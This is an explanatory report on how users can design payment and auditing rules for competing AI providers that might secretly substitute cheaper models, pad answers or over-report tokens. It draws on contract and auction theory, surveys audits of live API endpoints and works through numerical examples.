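# Mechanism design for hiring competing AI providers whose work the user cannot observe

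## Paying for AI work you cannot see being done

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to write rules for people or firms who pursue their own interests and know things the rule-writer does not. One recent application is buying work from AI companies. A user sends a task to a company that runs a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, and gets back an answer and a bill. The user does not see which model wrote the answer or how much computing it took. When several companies offer the service, the user has to choose one and decide how to pay it. Those two choices largely determine whether the company has any reason to deliver what it advertised.

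Two older fields are relevant here. Contract theory covers how to pay someone whose effort nobody can watch, and auction theory covers how to choose among sellers whose costs only they know. In both fields, the principal is the party that delegates the work and the agent is the party that does it. In this report, the principal is the user and the agent is the provider, the firm that runs the model.

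### One purchase, step by step

Providers usually bill by the token, a unit of text that is often only part of a word. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Pay for The Second-Best Service*, describe a market in which each provider posts a price per token and a user with many queries decides who gets each one. A single purchase runs like this:

1. The user picks a provider and sends it a prompt.
2. The provider chooses how to answer. It can run the model it advertised, a smaller one, or a copy stored at lower numerical precision.
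3. The model writes the answer, and the provider bears the cost of running it.
4. The provider reports how many tokens the answer took and bills for that number.
5. The user pays.
6. The user judges the answer, and takes that judgement into account when choosing a provider next time.

The user cannot see step 2, which can involve more than one decision. In the model in *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026), the provider chooses both the language model and the number of tokens to spend on reasoning, and the user observes only the quality of the output. The user also cannot see all of step 4. *Test-Time Compute Games* (Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) points out that users pay for every token a model generates, including intermediate ones that never appear in the answer. So a provider can substitute a cheaper model or inflate the bill.

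Step 6 mostly doesn't expose all this, because language models are random, and the same model can answer well one time and badly the next. Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen (2024), in *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts*, give the example of a healthcare organisation that wants the most advanced model to summarise its medical notes. The provider could send some of the notes to a cheaper model, knowing that the customer would put any poor summaries down to chance.

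Economists call the choice in step 2 a hidden action, and the problem it causes moral hazard. A hidden type is a fact about the provider that was true before the user contacted it, such as its computing costs or its model's ability. Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar (2026) make the same distinction in *Anytime Contracts for AI Services*. With moral hazard, the user may know the provider's type but can't see what it does, while with adverse selection, the type itself is uncertain. The usual remedy for a hidden action is to make pay depend on results, and for a hidden type it is to give the provider a reason to reveal it.

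### What a fixed price rewards

Suppose a hospital buys summaries of medical notes at $5 each. The provider has a good model, which costs it $3 per summary and produces an acceptable one 90% of the time, and a cheap model, which costs $1 and succeeds half the time. The hospital thinks it is buying the good one. The provider's average profit per summary depends on the payment rule:

| Payment per summary | Profit with the good model | Profit with the cheap model |
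| --- | --- | --- |
| $5 whatever the result | $2.00 | $4.00 |
| $8 whatever the result | $5.00 | $7.00 |
| $4 if acceptable, otherwise nothing | $0.60 | $1.00 |
| $5.50 if acceptable, otherwise nothing | $1.95 | $1.75 |

Paying a higher fixed price does not improve quality. The provider earns $2 more with the cheap model at $5, $8 or any other flat price, because it is paid the same either way. A payment for success can remove this advantage if it is large enough. Each dollar the hospital promises for an acceptable summary is worth 90 cents on average to a provider running the good model and 50 cents to one running the cheap model. That 40-cent difference has to cover the good model's extra $2 cost, so the payment must be at least $2 / 0.4 = $5. In general, the success payment must be at least the extra cost of the good model divided by the difference in success rates.

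The last two rows of the table are contracts, which are rules fixed in advance that set the payment based on what the user observes. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) sets out the conditions a contract normally has to meet. Limited liability means that the provider never has to pay the user. The participation constraint requires that the provider expect to do at least as well by accepting the contract as by declining it. The incentive constraint requires that the action the user wants be at least as profitable for the provider as any other. Both contracts meet the first two conditions, but only the $5.50 contract meets the third.

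At $5 the provider is indifferent, and the literature conventionally assumes that it breaks the tie in the user's favour. The hospital then pays $4.50 on average for work that costs $3. If an acceptable summary is worth $12 to the hospital, it comes out $6.30 ahead per summary, compared with $1 when it pays a flat $5 and the provider uses the cheap model. If the hospital could watch the provider's machines, it could pay $3 and keep $7.80, so being unable to observe the work costs it $1.50 per summary.

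Inducing the provider to use the good model is not always worth the extra payment. A contract of $2 per acceptable summary just covers the cheap model's cost. If acceptable summaries were worth only $8, the hospital would net $3.00 per summary with that contract, compared with $2.70 if it induced the good model. Dütting and colleagues describe the general procedure, which finds the least expensive contract that induces each possible action and then compares those contracts.

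This can be expensive with real models. Velasevic and colleagues take two older Anthropic models from a public leaderboard. Claude Opus 4.1 has a success rate of 61% and costs about 3.4 times as much to run as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which has a success rate of 50%. With these figures, the formula above gives an average payment of nearly four times what Opus 4.1 costs to run. The payment is this high because the success rates are so close that a pass or a fail is weak evidence of which model did the work.

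### What Holmström showed

The theory behind this arithmetic owes much to the economist Bengt Holmström. In *Moral hazard and observability*, Holmström (1979) studied an agent who privately chooses how hard to work. The principal sees only the outcome, which depends on both effort and luck, and looks for the best pay rule that satisfies the participation and incentive constraints.

Holmström proved that, under fairly general conditions, even the best rule for tying pay to outcomes leaves the parties strictly worse off than if effort were visible. This is because the agent dislikes risk, and such a rule makes his pay depend partly on things he can't control. Holmström also showed that bonuses and penalties should be larger when the outcome is stronger evidence that the agent did, or did not, do what he was supposed to. For a choice between two actions, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, his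 Nobel lecture (Holmström, 2016), expresses this evidence as a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a result under the high-effort action divided by its probability under the low-effort one. In the hospital's case, an acceptable summary has a ratio of 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8, which counts in the provider's favour, and a bad one has a ratio of 0.2.

The most cited result is the informativeness principle, which holds that an additional signal is worth including in the contract if and only if it gives information about the action beyond what the outcome already gives. This is true however noisy the signal is, as long as it is free to collect and use. In Holmström's example, a machine repairman's pay depends on how long the machine keeps running. If the principal can find out which component failed, the repairman should receive more when that component was outside his control. *The informativeness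 principle without the first-order approach* describes the principle as widely believed to be the most robust result in the moral hazard literature.

Dütting and colleagues, like most of the newer work, assume that the provider is risk neutral, meaning that it cares only about average profit. Holmström set that case aside in 1979 because moral hazard can then be avoided altogether. His lecture explains that the principal can avoid it by in effect renting the business to the agent. The hospital would charge the provider $7.80 per summary up front and pay it the full $12 for each acceptable one. The provider would choose the good model because it would receive the whole benefit, and it would break even on average. The hospital would keep $7.80 per summary, the same as if it could observe the provider's work. But whenever a summary failed, the provider would have paid the hospital $7.80 and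 received nothing back. Limited liability forbids that, so in most models of AI services, hidden action is costly because of limited liability rather than fear of risk.

When a risk-neutral provider with limited liability chooses between two models, the cheapest contract pays only for the result with the highest likelihood ratio, the one that is the strongest evidence of the good model. A new signal therefore helps only if it produces a result that is stronger evidence of the good model than "acceptable" is. Suppose the hospital adds a second, unreliable check to acceptable summaries. The check passes 80% of the good model's acceptable summaries and 60% of the cheap model's, so the good model now clears both checks 72% of the time and the cheap one 30%. The hospital has to promise about $4.76 for a summary that clears both, and its average payment falls from $4.50 to about $3.43, even though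 the new check wrongly rejects a fifth of the good model's acceptable work.

### Choosing among sellers

So far we have assumed a single provider. *Repeated Contracting with Multiple Non-Myopic Agents* (Collina, Gupta and Roth, 2024) notes that classical contract theory barely covers how the principal chooses whom to hire. Choosing among providers requires a mechanism, which is the set of rules the user announces for selecting and paying them.

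The standard example is the second-price auction, which the economist William Vickrey recommended for sealed bids in *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* (1961). When the auctioneer is buying, sellers submit sealed offers, and the seller with the lowest offer wins and is paid the second-lowest offer. Suppose three providers can do the same job equally well at costs of $3, $4 and $6. If each bids its cost, the $3 provider wins and is paid $4, for a profit of $1.

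The $3 provider can't do better by bidding something other than its cost. If it bids $3.50, it still wins and receives $4. If it bids $4.50, it loses the job and the $1 profit. The $4 provider could win by bidding $2.50, but it would be paid $3 and lose $1 on the work. A provider's bid affects whether it wins but not how much it is paid if it does. Bidding its true cost is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning one that does at least as well as any alternative, whatever the others bid. A mechanism is incentive compatible if each provider does best by behaving as the designer intends. If the winner were paid its own bid instead, the $3 provider would have to guess its rivals' costs and try to bid just under $4.

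Vickrey was explicit that the argument assumes no collusion. If the $4 provider agrees to bid $7, the winner collects $6.

Token prices today mostly aren't set by this kind of competition. In *Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference*, Rontogiannis, Artola Velasco and Gomez Rodriguez (2026) imagine two providers. The first charges $0.06 per token and has costs of $0.01, while the second charges $0.07 and has costs of $0.04. If their answers are equally good and equally long, a sensible user chooses the first and pays $0.06. If the two competed on price for that user's task, the first would have to lower its price to $0.04, where the second can no longer profitably undercut it.

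### Why the user has both problems at once

The auction example assumed that all three providers would do the job to the same standard, and the auction goes wrong without that assumption. Suppose the $3 winner also has the hospital's $1 cheap model available. It receives $4 whatever it delivers, so it earns $1 by honouring the deal and $3 by using the cheap model. Worse, a provider that plans from the start to use the cheap model has a true cost of $1, so it truthfully bids $1, and the auction, working as designed, gives the job to whichever provider intends to spend least on it.

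A contract alone has the opposite weakness, because the $5 success payment was calculated from the provider's costs, which the hospital doesn't know. If the good model cost $4 to run rather than $3, the payment would have to be $7.50. A provider whose cost is really $3 therefore has an incentive to claim $4, which would raise its average profit per summary from $1.50 to $3.75.

*Contracts with Private Cost per Unit-of-Effort* (2021) treats the two problems together. The agent first reports its cost, and the contract then sets the payments and prescribes an action. To be incentive compatible, the contract must make it best for the agent to report truthfully and then to take the prescribed action. The second requirement is harder to secure than anything in an ordinary auction, because an auctioneer can enforce the decision about who gets the job, while a principal can only recommend how the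 agent should do it. Dye and Sridharan (2005), in *Moral Hazard Severity and Contract Design*, studied an agent who must both exert effort and announce honestly when a project is ready. They found that in this setting Holmström's informativeness principle is not enough on its own to determine which variables belong in the contract.

### The designer's decisions

A buyer first has to determine what the provider can hide, because a payment rule that guards against substituted models may not prevent padded bills. The buyer then has to choose whether to pay for tokens, completed tasks or results. Paying for results requires measuring them, which also costs money. The hospital's second check saves it about $1.07 per summary, so it is worth running if it costs less than that.

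The choice of provider comes after these, since the user can't judge a low bid without knowing what quality it buys. The remaining problem is keeping the chosen provider honest once it has the work. The user can withhold payment for poor results or withhold future queries. Cao and colleagues use the threat of withholding future queries to make the winner deliver roughly the value that the second-best provider would have delivered honestly.

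## What a provider can hide, and which unit of payment invites it

The hospital's provider could hide only which of two models wrote the summary. Real providers have more options, which Cao and colleagues sort into two groups. In the first, the provider spends less than it should by running a smaller model, running a lower-precision (quantized) copy, or cutting back the reasoning the model does before it answers. In the second, the provider reports more tokens than the model produced.

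Two other papers add to this list. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) studies gateways, companies that resell access to many firms' models through a single account, and points out that a gateway can silently drop part of a long conversation before passing it to the model. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) considers a provider that runs the advertised model and counts its tokens correctly, but secretly makes it write far more than it otherwise would.

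### Under-treatment, over-treatment and overcharging

Doctors and mechanics can do much the same things. Economists call their services credence goods because the buyer often can't tell, even afterwards, whether the service was the right one. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, a 2006 survey of this literature by Uwe Dulleck and Rudolf Kerschbamer, distinguishes three problems. Under-treatment is providing less than the buyer needs, over-treatment is providing more, and overcharging is billing for a more expensive service than the one provided.

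Model substitution is always overcharging in this sense, because the hospital pays the good model's price for the cheap model's work. It is also under-treatment when the cheap model's summary isn't good enough, which happens half the time in the hospital's case.

Dulleck and Kerschbamer also discuss two conditions that limit the harm. If the seller is liable when a service fails, under-treatment is no longer profitable. If the buyer can verify which service he received, the seller can't overcharge. Neither condition holds in an ordinary purchase of AI work. Paying by measured quality creates something like liability, and audits are an attempt at verification. Verification doesn't always prevent over-treatment, which is profitable whenever the seller earns more on the larger job.

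What the user pays for largely determines which of these actions a provider has reason to take. The table below shows which hidden actions raise the provider's profit. This assumes that every token or character sells for more than it costs to produce, and that the user notices nothing.

| Hidden action | Kind of problem | Flat price per answer | Price per token | Price per character of the answer |
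| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cheaper or quantized model | Overcharging, and under-treatment if the answer suffers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Less reasoning than was sold | Overcharging, and under-treatment if the answer suffers | Yes | Only if it bills for the reasoning it skipped | Yes |
| More hidden reasoning than is useful | Over-treatment | No | Yes | No |
| Padding in the answer | Over-treatment | No | Yes | Yes |
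| Reporting more tokens than the model produced | Overcharging | No | Yes | No |

Every unit of payment rewards some of these actions, and all of them reward a cheaper model. Per-token pay has the longest list.

### Why per-token pay rewards a longer count

A user who can read an answer still can't tell how many tokens the model generated, because the same text can be split into tokens in different ways. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks for the oldest city in the world. The model answers "Damascus", which it produces as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus". But the model's vocabulary also contains "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus", so the provider can report four tokens without changing the text the user sees.

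In their model, the provider's profit on an answer is:

profit = price of the reported tokens − cost of generating the actual tokens − cost of working out what to report

Reporting a longer sequence raises the first term and doesn't affect the second. The third can be zero, because the provider can split tokens into smaller ones without running the model again.

Suppose a million tokens sell for $10 and cost $4 to generate, and the provider answers "Damascus" a million times. If it reports the two tokens it generated per answer, it collects $20, spends $8 and earns $12. If it reports four, it collects $40, still spends $8, and earns $32. The user values the text rather than the tokens, and the text is the same in both cases, so the user can't detect the misreport from the answer.

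Competition can make over-reporting of tokens worse. Artola Velasco and colleagues imagine an honest provider that faces a new rival serving the same model. The rival advertises half the price per token and reports twice as many tokens. Its users pay the same total as the honest provider's users, but anyone comparing advertised prices will choose the rival. Price competition helps users only if they can count the units they pay for.

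One remedy is to make providers publish the probabilities that the model assigned to every possible next token with each answer. The user could then object to a reported split that the model would almost never have produced. Artola Velasco and colleagues show that this helps only partly. They prove that finding the longest split that still looks plausible is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient method for all cases. But a dishonest provider doesn't need the longest split. On a small Llama model, a simple shortcut would let a provider overcharge by up to 11.2% when the model could choose from almost its whole range of likely tokens, and by 0.28% when the range was narrower. These figures come from a setting that makes the model's word choices unusually varied, as in creative writing.

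### Paying by the character

Their preferred remedy is to change the unit of payment. If a pricing rule gives the provider no reason to misreport how an answer splits into tokens, then any two ways of splitting the same text must cost the same. Otherwise, a provider whose model produced the cheaper split would report the more expensive one. So the price can depend only on the text.

A further requirement is that the price of an answer equal the sum of the prices of its tokens. Most vocabularies include each character as its own token, so the provider could report the answer one character at a time. The price of any token must therefore equal the sum of the prices of its characters. If all characters have the same price, the only rule that works is a fixed price per character. A fixed price per token fails the test if some tokens are longer than others.

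To switch to charging per character, a provider multiplies its price per token by the average number of tokens per character in a sample of its answers. In our example, if that average is 0.25, $10 per million tokens becomes $2.50 per million characters. A million copies of "Damascus" contain 8 million characters and cost $20, whether the provider reports two tokens per answer or four.

The plain-language summary of *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* calls this the only fair pricing scheme, but the theorem covers only prices that add up token by token and misreports that leave the text unchanged. A flat fee per answer or a payment for passing a test also gives the provider no reason to misreport tokens.

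Pay per character also moves some risk onto the provider, whose costs still depend on tokens. If the model generates an eight-character word as four tokens, a million copies cost $16 to produce and bring in $20. The profit margin falls from 60% to 20%. At six tokens, the provider loses $4. Artola Velasco and colleagues tested this on 600 multilingual prompts with the same small Llama model. For a provider with an average margin of 20%, about 92% of answers remained profitable. The unprofitable ones tended to answer prompts in languages other than English, which models split into more tokens.

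The plain-language summary describes this as a benefit, because speakers of those languages currently pay more for the same amount of text. But I think a designer should also expect some providers to respond by serving those languages badly or charging their speakers a separate rate. On the positive side, providers gain a reason to develop vocabularies that need fewer tokens for the same text.

### What pay per character leaves open

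Paying per character does not discourage model substitution. The provider collects the same $20 for "Damascus" whichever model wrote it, so it profits most by using the cheapest model that can produce an eight-letter answer. The hospital's flat price has the same problem.

Paying by the character also does nothing about padding, as Artola Velasco and colleagues acknowledge. Chen and colleagues tested five ways for a provider to lengthen answers on four open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can download. All five raised the average length to more than ten times normal, while accuracy fell by only 1.9 percentage points on average. The extra characters are really there, so a user who pays by the character pays for all of them. A spending limit or a maximum length caps the loss but doesn't show whether the provider padded the answer.

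A third gap is hidden reasoning, which users pay for but never see. Pay per character works because users can count the characters, which they can't do for hidden reasoning. If the provider charges by the character for that reasoning, it can overstate the number. If it charges only for the visible answer, it bears the cost of reasoning without being paid for it, so it has a reason to cut the reasoning short. This limits what pay per character can achieve for models that reason at length.

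### What audits of live services have found

All of this concerns what providers have reason to do. Several groups have tried to measure what they actually do.

In the summer of 2024, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (*Model Equality Testing*, 2024) tested 31 endpoints, the addresses at which providers offer particular models. The endpoints belonged to nine companies selling access to four of Meta's Llama models. Meta publishes the weights of these models, the numbers that define them, so the researchers could run the originals themselves.

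The test compared each endpoint with the original model by sending both the same 20 to 25 prompts, collecting about ten answers per prompt from each, and counting how many positions differed between pairs of answers. If both sources run the same model in the same way, two answers from different sources should differ about as much as two from the same source. An endpoint failed only if it differed from both the full-precision weights and the common 16-bit version, so the test didn't penalise ordinary rounding.

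Eleven of the 31 endpoints failed. Four were Perplexity's and three were Amazon Bedrock's, while Azure, Deepinfra, Together and Anyscale had no failures. (The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI.) Some of the failing endpoints differed from Meta's weights as much as an entirely different model would. Each audit cost less than $1.

The more recent audits mostly concern resellers, and their results are worse. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, including in countries where the official service is unavailable. The researchers found 17 such services used in 187 academic papers, and tested three of the services on eight models each.

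The main method was fingerprinting, which identifies a model from its answers to a set of chosen questions. It indicated that 11 of the 24 endpoints were not running the model they advertised. The researchers also tested the method on six endpoints of their own, where they knew which model was running. It wrongly flagged endpoints running the advertised model 3% of the time and missed 5% of substitutions. With a 3% false alarm rate, fewer than one of the 11 would be a false alarm on average.

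Only seven of the 11 cases fit a provider trying to save money. Of these, two services that advertised GPT-5 gave answers resembling those of GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. Another two that sold DeepSeek's reasoning model seemed to be running its non-reasoning one, which is the clearest example here of providers supplying less reasoning than they sold. In the other four cases, the fingerprint matched a larger or newer model from the same family, such as GPT-4o in place of GPT-4o-mini. A provider trying to cut costs would be unlikely to choose such a model, so I think careless routing or fingerprinting errors explain these cases.

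Buyers who rely on their own spot checks may miss even the clear cases, because a substitute model can score almost as well as the real one on some tests. One service offering GPT-4o-mini appeared to supply Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, instead. When Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B directly, it scored 43% on a set of hard science questions, against 45% for the real GPT-4o-mini, but only 3% on competition mathematics, against 14%.

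Conversely, all three services passed the fingerprint test used to identify Gemini 2.5 Flash, yet the model's accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37% through them and 84% through Google. Zhang and colleagues could not establish why. For a hospital, this loss of accuracy is worse than most of the substitutions.

Bills can be wrong as well. Lin and colleagues audited ten commercial gateways by comparing each charge with their own calculation. They counted the tokens themselves and applied the published prices, including any discount for text the gateway had already stored. The largest gap was 62.8%. They also found models that changed without notice and conversations in which the model lost track of what the user said earlier.

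The evidence on padding is the weakest. Chen and colleagues audited 15 services that offered GPT models by asking each one 20 questions, once unchanged and once with an added request for a longer answer. A service that already pads its answers has little room to lengthen them further, so a small increase is suspicious. Seven of the 15 crossed the threshold for suspicion.

All four services selling the older GPT-4o-mini passed the audit, while seven of the 11 selling other models failed. But six of those seven landed exactly on the threshold, which the researchers had calibrated on open-weight models of moderate size. The newer models may respond less to a request for a longer answer, in which case the audit would flag them even if no service were padding. Running the same test on OpenAI's own service would help settle whether that explains the failures.

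### Why a mismatch does not show intent

These audits establish that an endpoint's output differed from what the advertised model produces, but they can't establish that anyone meant to cheat. Zhang and colleagues call it a "deceptive model claim" when a service is sold under one model's name but its fingerprint matches a different model, and they say that the phrase doesn't establish the operator's intent. Chen and colleagues say the same of the seven services they audited, which they keep anonymous.

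An honest provider can fail an audit for many reasons. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, note that a provider might send requests to a different version of a model because the requested one is overloaded. They also sent 100 prompts to several providers' copies of two open-weight models, with deliberate randomness switched off, and ran the same models locally. The answers never matched exactly, probably because of differences in hardware and software. *API-TAIL* (2026) adds that honest providers choose their own settings, usually without documenting them. It therefore argues that an auditor should compare an endpoint with the range of ways someone might honestly run the model, rather than with a single copy.

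Some audits already handle this fairly well. The one in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) flagged a switch to a different model 78% of the time, but flagged a slight change in temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are, only 8% of the time. It also flagged 61% of cases in which the same model reasoned for much longer or shorter. The paper treats such changes as legitimate adjustments. But if the buyer had paid for the longer reasoning, shortening it would be one of the hidden actions in the table, and the audit can't distinguish the two cases.

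The hospital can refuse to pay for a bad summary without asking why it was bad, so intent matters less for payment than it would in court. Intent matters more if the hospital wants to punish a provider for failing an audit, because false alarms would then harm honest firms. If one endpoint in ten substitutes models, the error rates that Zhang and colleagues measured for fingerprinting imply that about 78% of the endpoints that fail are substituting models. If only one in a hundred does, the figure drops to 24%. A single failed audit therefore usually justifies another test, but not ending the contract.

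### What an outside auditor can establish

An auditor who sees only the text struggles to detect small changes to the model. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to tell a model's answers from its quantized copy's, and got about 50% accuracy, no better than guessing. Earlier researchers had reached about 98% when they used the same approach to tell entirely different models apart. Asking the model what it is doesn't help much. Models tend to give their family name at best, and the provider can instruct them to give a different one.

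Substituting only some of the time makes detection harder still. When Cai and colleagues mixed answers from a quantized copy into those of the original, Gao and colleagues' test did no better than chance when the copy wrote 20% of the answers. Sending a fifth of the hospital's summaries to the cheap model would save the provider an average of 40 cents per summary. The cheap model is a cruder substitute than a quantized copy and so easier to catch, but the provider has the same incentive to substitute too rarely to be detected. A provider can also try to recognise the auditor's questions, such as those from a well-known benchmark, and use the real model for them. An auditor should therefore use questions that look like the buyer's ordinary work.

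Audits work much better when the provider reveals the probability that the model gave to each token. An auditor with a copy of the model can compare these probabilities with those from her copy, which can reveal even quantization. Cai and colleagues consider this the strongest software method. However, it rules out most proprietary models, because the auditor has no copy of them, and a provider can defeat it by not publishing the probabilities. Of the 11 providers that Cai and colleagues surveyed in March 2025, four published none.

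Misreported token counts are easier to detect. In *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025), the auditor also has access to the model's probabilities, which she uses to estimate how many tokens the model would need on average to write the exact text of each answer. She compares this estimate with the number on the bill and, in effect, places a series of bets that the provider is overstating its counts. Her stake grows when the billed number is higher than her estimate and shrinks when it is lower.

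Against an honest provider these bets are fair, so the chance that the auditor's stake ever grows twentyfold is at most one in 20. If it does, she reports the provider. In experiments, this caught each kind of misreporting within about 70 answers, while keeping the risk of accusing an honest provider below 5%. Under certain technical conditions, a provider that keeps misreporting is guaranteed to be caught eventually, even if the auditor does not know how it chooses what to report. Anyone could run such an audit on open-weight models today, but for proprietary models the provider or a regulator would have to give the auditor access.

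Some overcharging for extra computing cannot be detected statistically. *Strategic Self-Consistency* (Qiu, Artola Velasco and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) finds that even the best possible audit leaves substantial room for it.

### What attested hardware can establish

Instead of inferring the model from its answers, a user can have the machine certify what it is running. A trusted execution environment is an isolated part of a processor that even the machine's owner can't read or alter. It can issue a signed statement, called an attestation, of the code and data loaded into it. A user who knows the digital fingerprint of the advertised model's files can check it against the attestation. This also removes the problem of partial substitution, since the user no longer has to draw conclusions from a sample of answers.

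Cai and colleagues measured the slowdown on an Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip that supports this protection, using a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. With 64 requests running at once, the protected version produced about 3% fewer tokens per second, and users waited 16% longer for the first token. With a single request, it was about 15% slower. Commercial providers handle many requests at once, so their slowdown would be closer to 3%. That is small compared with the savings from running a cheaper model, which amount to two thirds of costs for the hospital's provider.

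Cai and colleagues see adoption as the main barrier. The provider has to install the right hardware and agree to issue attestations, and the software that runs the model has to be open to inspection, or the user can't tell what an attestation refers to. Someone has to publish a trustworthy fingerprint of the model. This is easy for open-weight models but harder for proprietary ones, where the user would have to take the developer's word that the fingerprinted file is the named model. The user also has to trust the chip maker instead of the provider.

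Even a perfect attestation covers only what the hardware measures. It can prove that the advertised model ran at full precision and, if it also covers the software that counts tokens, that the bill is accurate. It may not reveal a hidden instruction to write at length unless it also covers the provider's prompts and settings. If the provider openly runs a model that reasons for ten minutes about a question that needed only one, the attestation will confirm the time spent but not show that most of it was unnecessary.

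## Paying one provider by measured quality

A user who pays by results doesn't have to find out which model the provider ran, as long as the model the user wants is also the most profitable for the provider. To set the payment, the user has to know how often each model passes a quality test and roughly how much the models' costs differ.

### The smallest payment that works

If the user pays a fixed amount for each answer that passes the test and nothing for the others, the rule behind the hospital's $5 applies:

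payment per pass ≥ cost gap / gap in pass rates

The table applies this rule to two tasks. On both, the best model costs 2 cents more per answer than the cheaper one.

| | Easier task | Harder task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best model's pass rate | 80% | 40% |
| Cheaper model's pass rate | 70% | 20% |
| Smallest payment per pass | 2¢ / 0.10 = 20¢ | 2¢ / 0.20 = 10¢ |
| Average payment per answer | 16¢ | 4¢ |

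The harder task needs only half the payment per pass, even though both models fail at it much more often, because the provider loses more passes by switching to the cheaper model. If a harder set of questions lowered both pass rates by 30 points, the provider would lose the same income whichever model it used, so its choice between them wouldn't change. The user's average bill would fall, however. Pass rates of 80% and 60% also require a payment of 10 cents per pass, but the user then pays an average of 8 cents per answer rather than 4, because more answers pass.

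The payment must also cover the provider's costs. If the two models cost 12 and 10 cents per answer, 10 cents per pass on the harder task brings in only 4 cents per answer, so the provider will turn the work down unless it gets at least 30 cents per pass. The same rule gives this figure if we treat declining the work as a model that costs nothing and never passes.

If the provider has several alternatives to the model the user wants, the user applies the rule to each and pays the highest resulting amount. Suppose the hospital's provider also has a mid-range model that costs $2 and produces an acceptable summary 80% of the time. The good model costs only $1 more but is only 10 points better, so the payment needed to get the provider to use it rises from $5 to $10. An acceptable summary is worth $12 to the hospital, so it would keep an average of $1.80 per summary. The hospital would do better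 to pay $3.33, which is enough to get the provider to use the mid-range model. It would then keep an average of $6.93, more than it could when the provider had only two models.

### Partial substitution

Payment by results also discourages partial substitution, which many audits fail to detect. A provider that sends a random fifth of the summaries to the cheap model earns a weighted average of the two models' profits. If the good model is more profitable, every summary sent to the cheap one lowers the provider's profit, even if no one detects the switch.

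A provider that can recognise easy notes will still substitute the cheap model on them. Suppose both models always succeed on half of the hospital's notes, while on the other half the good model succeeds 80% of the time and the cheap one never does. The overall success rates are still 90% and 50%. At $5 per acceptable summary, the provider earns $4 on an easy note with the cheap model and $2 with the good one. On a hard note, it earns $1 on average with the good model and loses $1 with the cheap one.

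The hospital still gets acceptable summaries 90% of the time for an average of $4.50. It hasn't received the model it was promised, but it has lost nothing if "acceptable" covers everything it cares about.

### Errors in the pass rates

Because the gap in pass rates is the denominator, small errors in estimating it can greatly change the payment needed. If the user estimates the 80% and 70% pass rates by giving each model a different random set of 1,000 questions, the margin of error on the 10-point gap is nearly 4 points, so the payment needed could be from about 15 to 32 cents. A user who offers exactly 20 cents has roughly an even chance of paying too little to get the best model. Offering more reduces that risk, and doing so costs less when the models' pass rates are far apart.

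A noisy test has a similar effect. If the test gives the wrong verdict on a random tenth of answers, the measured pass rates become 74% and 66%, so the gap shrinks to 8 points and the payment rises to 25 cents. Saig and colleagues prove more generally that the user can make up for a noisy evaluator by paying more.

### When the user doesn't know the provider's costs

Users can estimate pass rates from past data or public benchmarks, but costs are harder to estimate because they depend on the provider's hardware and software. Saig and colleagues therefore look for cost-robust contracts, which require the user to know only an upper limit on the cost gap between the best model and the cheapest one. Such a contract makes the best model the provider's most profitable choice for every set of costs within that limit, as long as better models cost more.

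The proof covers only the worst case, because a contract that works there works in every other case. A provider is more tempted to use a cheaper model the less that model costs, so the worst case for the user is when every alternative costs as little as the cheapest one and the best model exceeds that cost by the full limit.

If the hospital knew only that the cost gap between its provider's original two models was at most $2.50, it would pay $2.50 / 0.4 = $6.25 per acceptable summary. If the true gap is $2, this is 25% more than necessary. Saig and colleagues show that if the best model costs between *a* and *b* more than each alternative, the largest payment in the cheapest cost-robust contract is at most *b* / *a* times what it would be if the user knew the costs.

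### Contracts as statistical tests

The main result of Saig and colleagues connects these contracts to hypothesis testing, the part of statistics that deals with deciding between explanations of data. Imagine a test that looks at an answer's score and decides whether the best model wrote it. Three rates describe its performance:

- The true positive rate (TP) is how often it accepts the best model's answers.
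- The false negative rate (FN) is how often it rejects them, which is 1 − TP.
- The false positive rate (FP) is how often it accepts a cheaper model's answers. With several cheaper models, this is the highest of their rates.

Now let the user pay an amount *B* whenever the test accepts. The provider earns *B* × TP on average with the best model and at most *B* × FP with a cheaper one. The difference must cover the limit on the cost gap, *b*, so *B* must be at least *b* / (TP − FP). Rewriting this gives the two formulas in the theorem:

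largest payment = *b* / (1 − (FP + FN))

average payment = *b* / (1 − FP / TP)

For the hospital, FP is 0.5, FN is 0.1 and *b* is $2. The formulas give $5 and $4.50, as before.

To limit the most it could pay for one answer, a user should therefore choose the test with the lowest sum of error rates. To limit the average bill, it should choose the test with the lowest ratio of false positives to true positives. Saig and colleagues prove that no other cost-robust contract, even one that pays different amounts for different scores, does better on either measure. A partial payment for a score corresponds to a test that accepts that score only some of the time.

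With only pass and fail, both aims lead to the same contract. They separate once the test has more grades. Suppose the hospital also distinguishes excellent summaries from merely adequate ones:

| Grade | Good model | Cheap model | Likelihood ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poor | 10% | 50% | 0.2 |
| Adequate | 60% | 35% | 1.7 |
| Excellent | 30% | 15% | 2.0 |

Paying $5 for any summary that is adequate or better has the lowest maximum payment and costs $4.50 on average. Paying only for excellent summaries lowers the average to $4.00, but the provider then gets $13.33 for each excellent summary and nothing for the other 70%. A small provider might refuse such an uncertain income, although providers in the models care only about the average.

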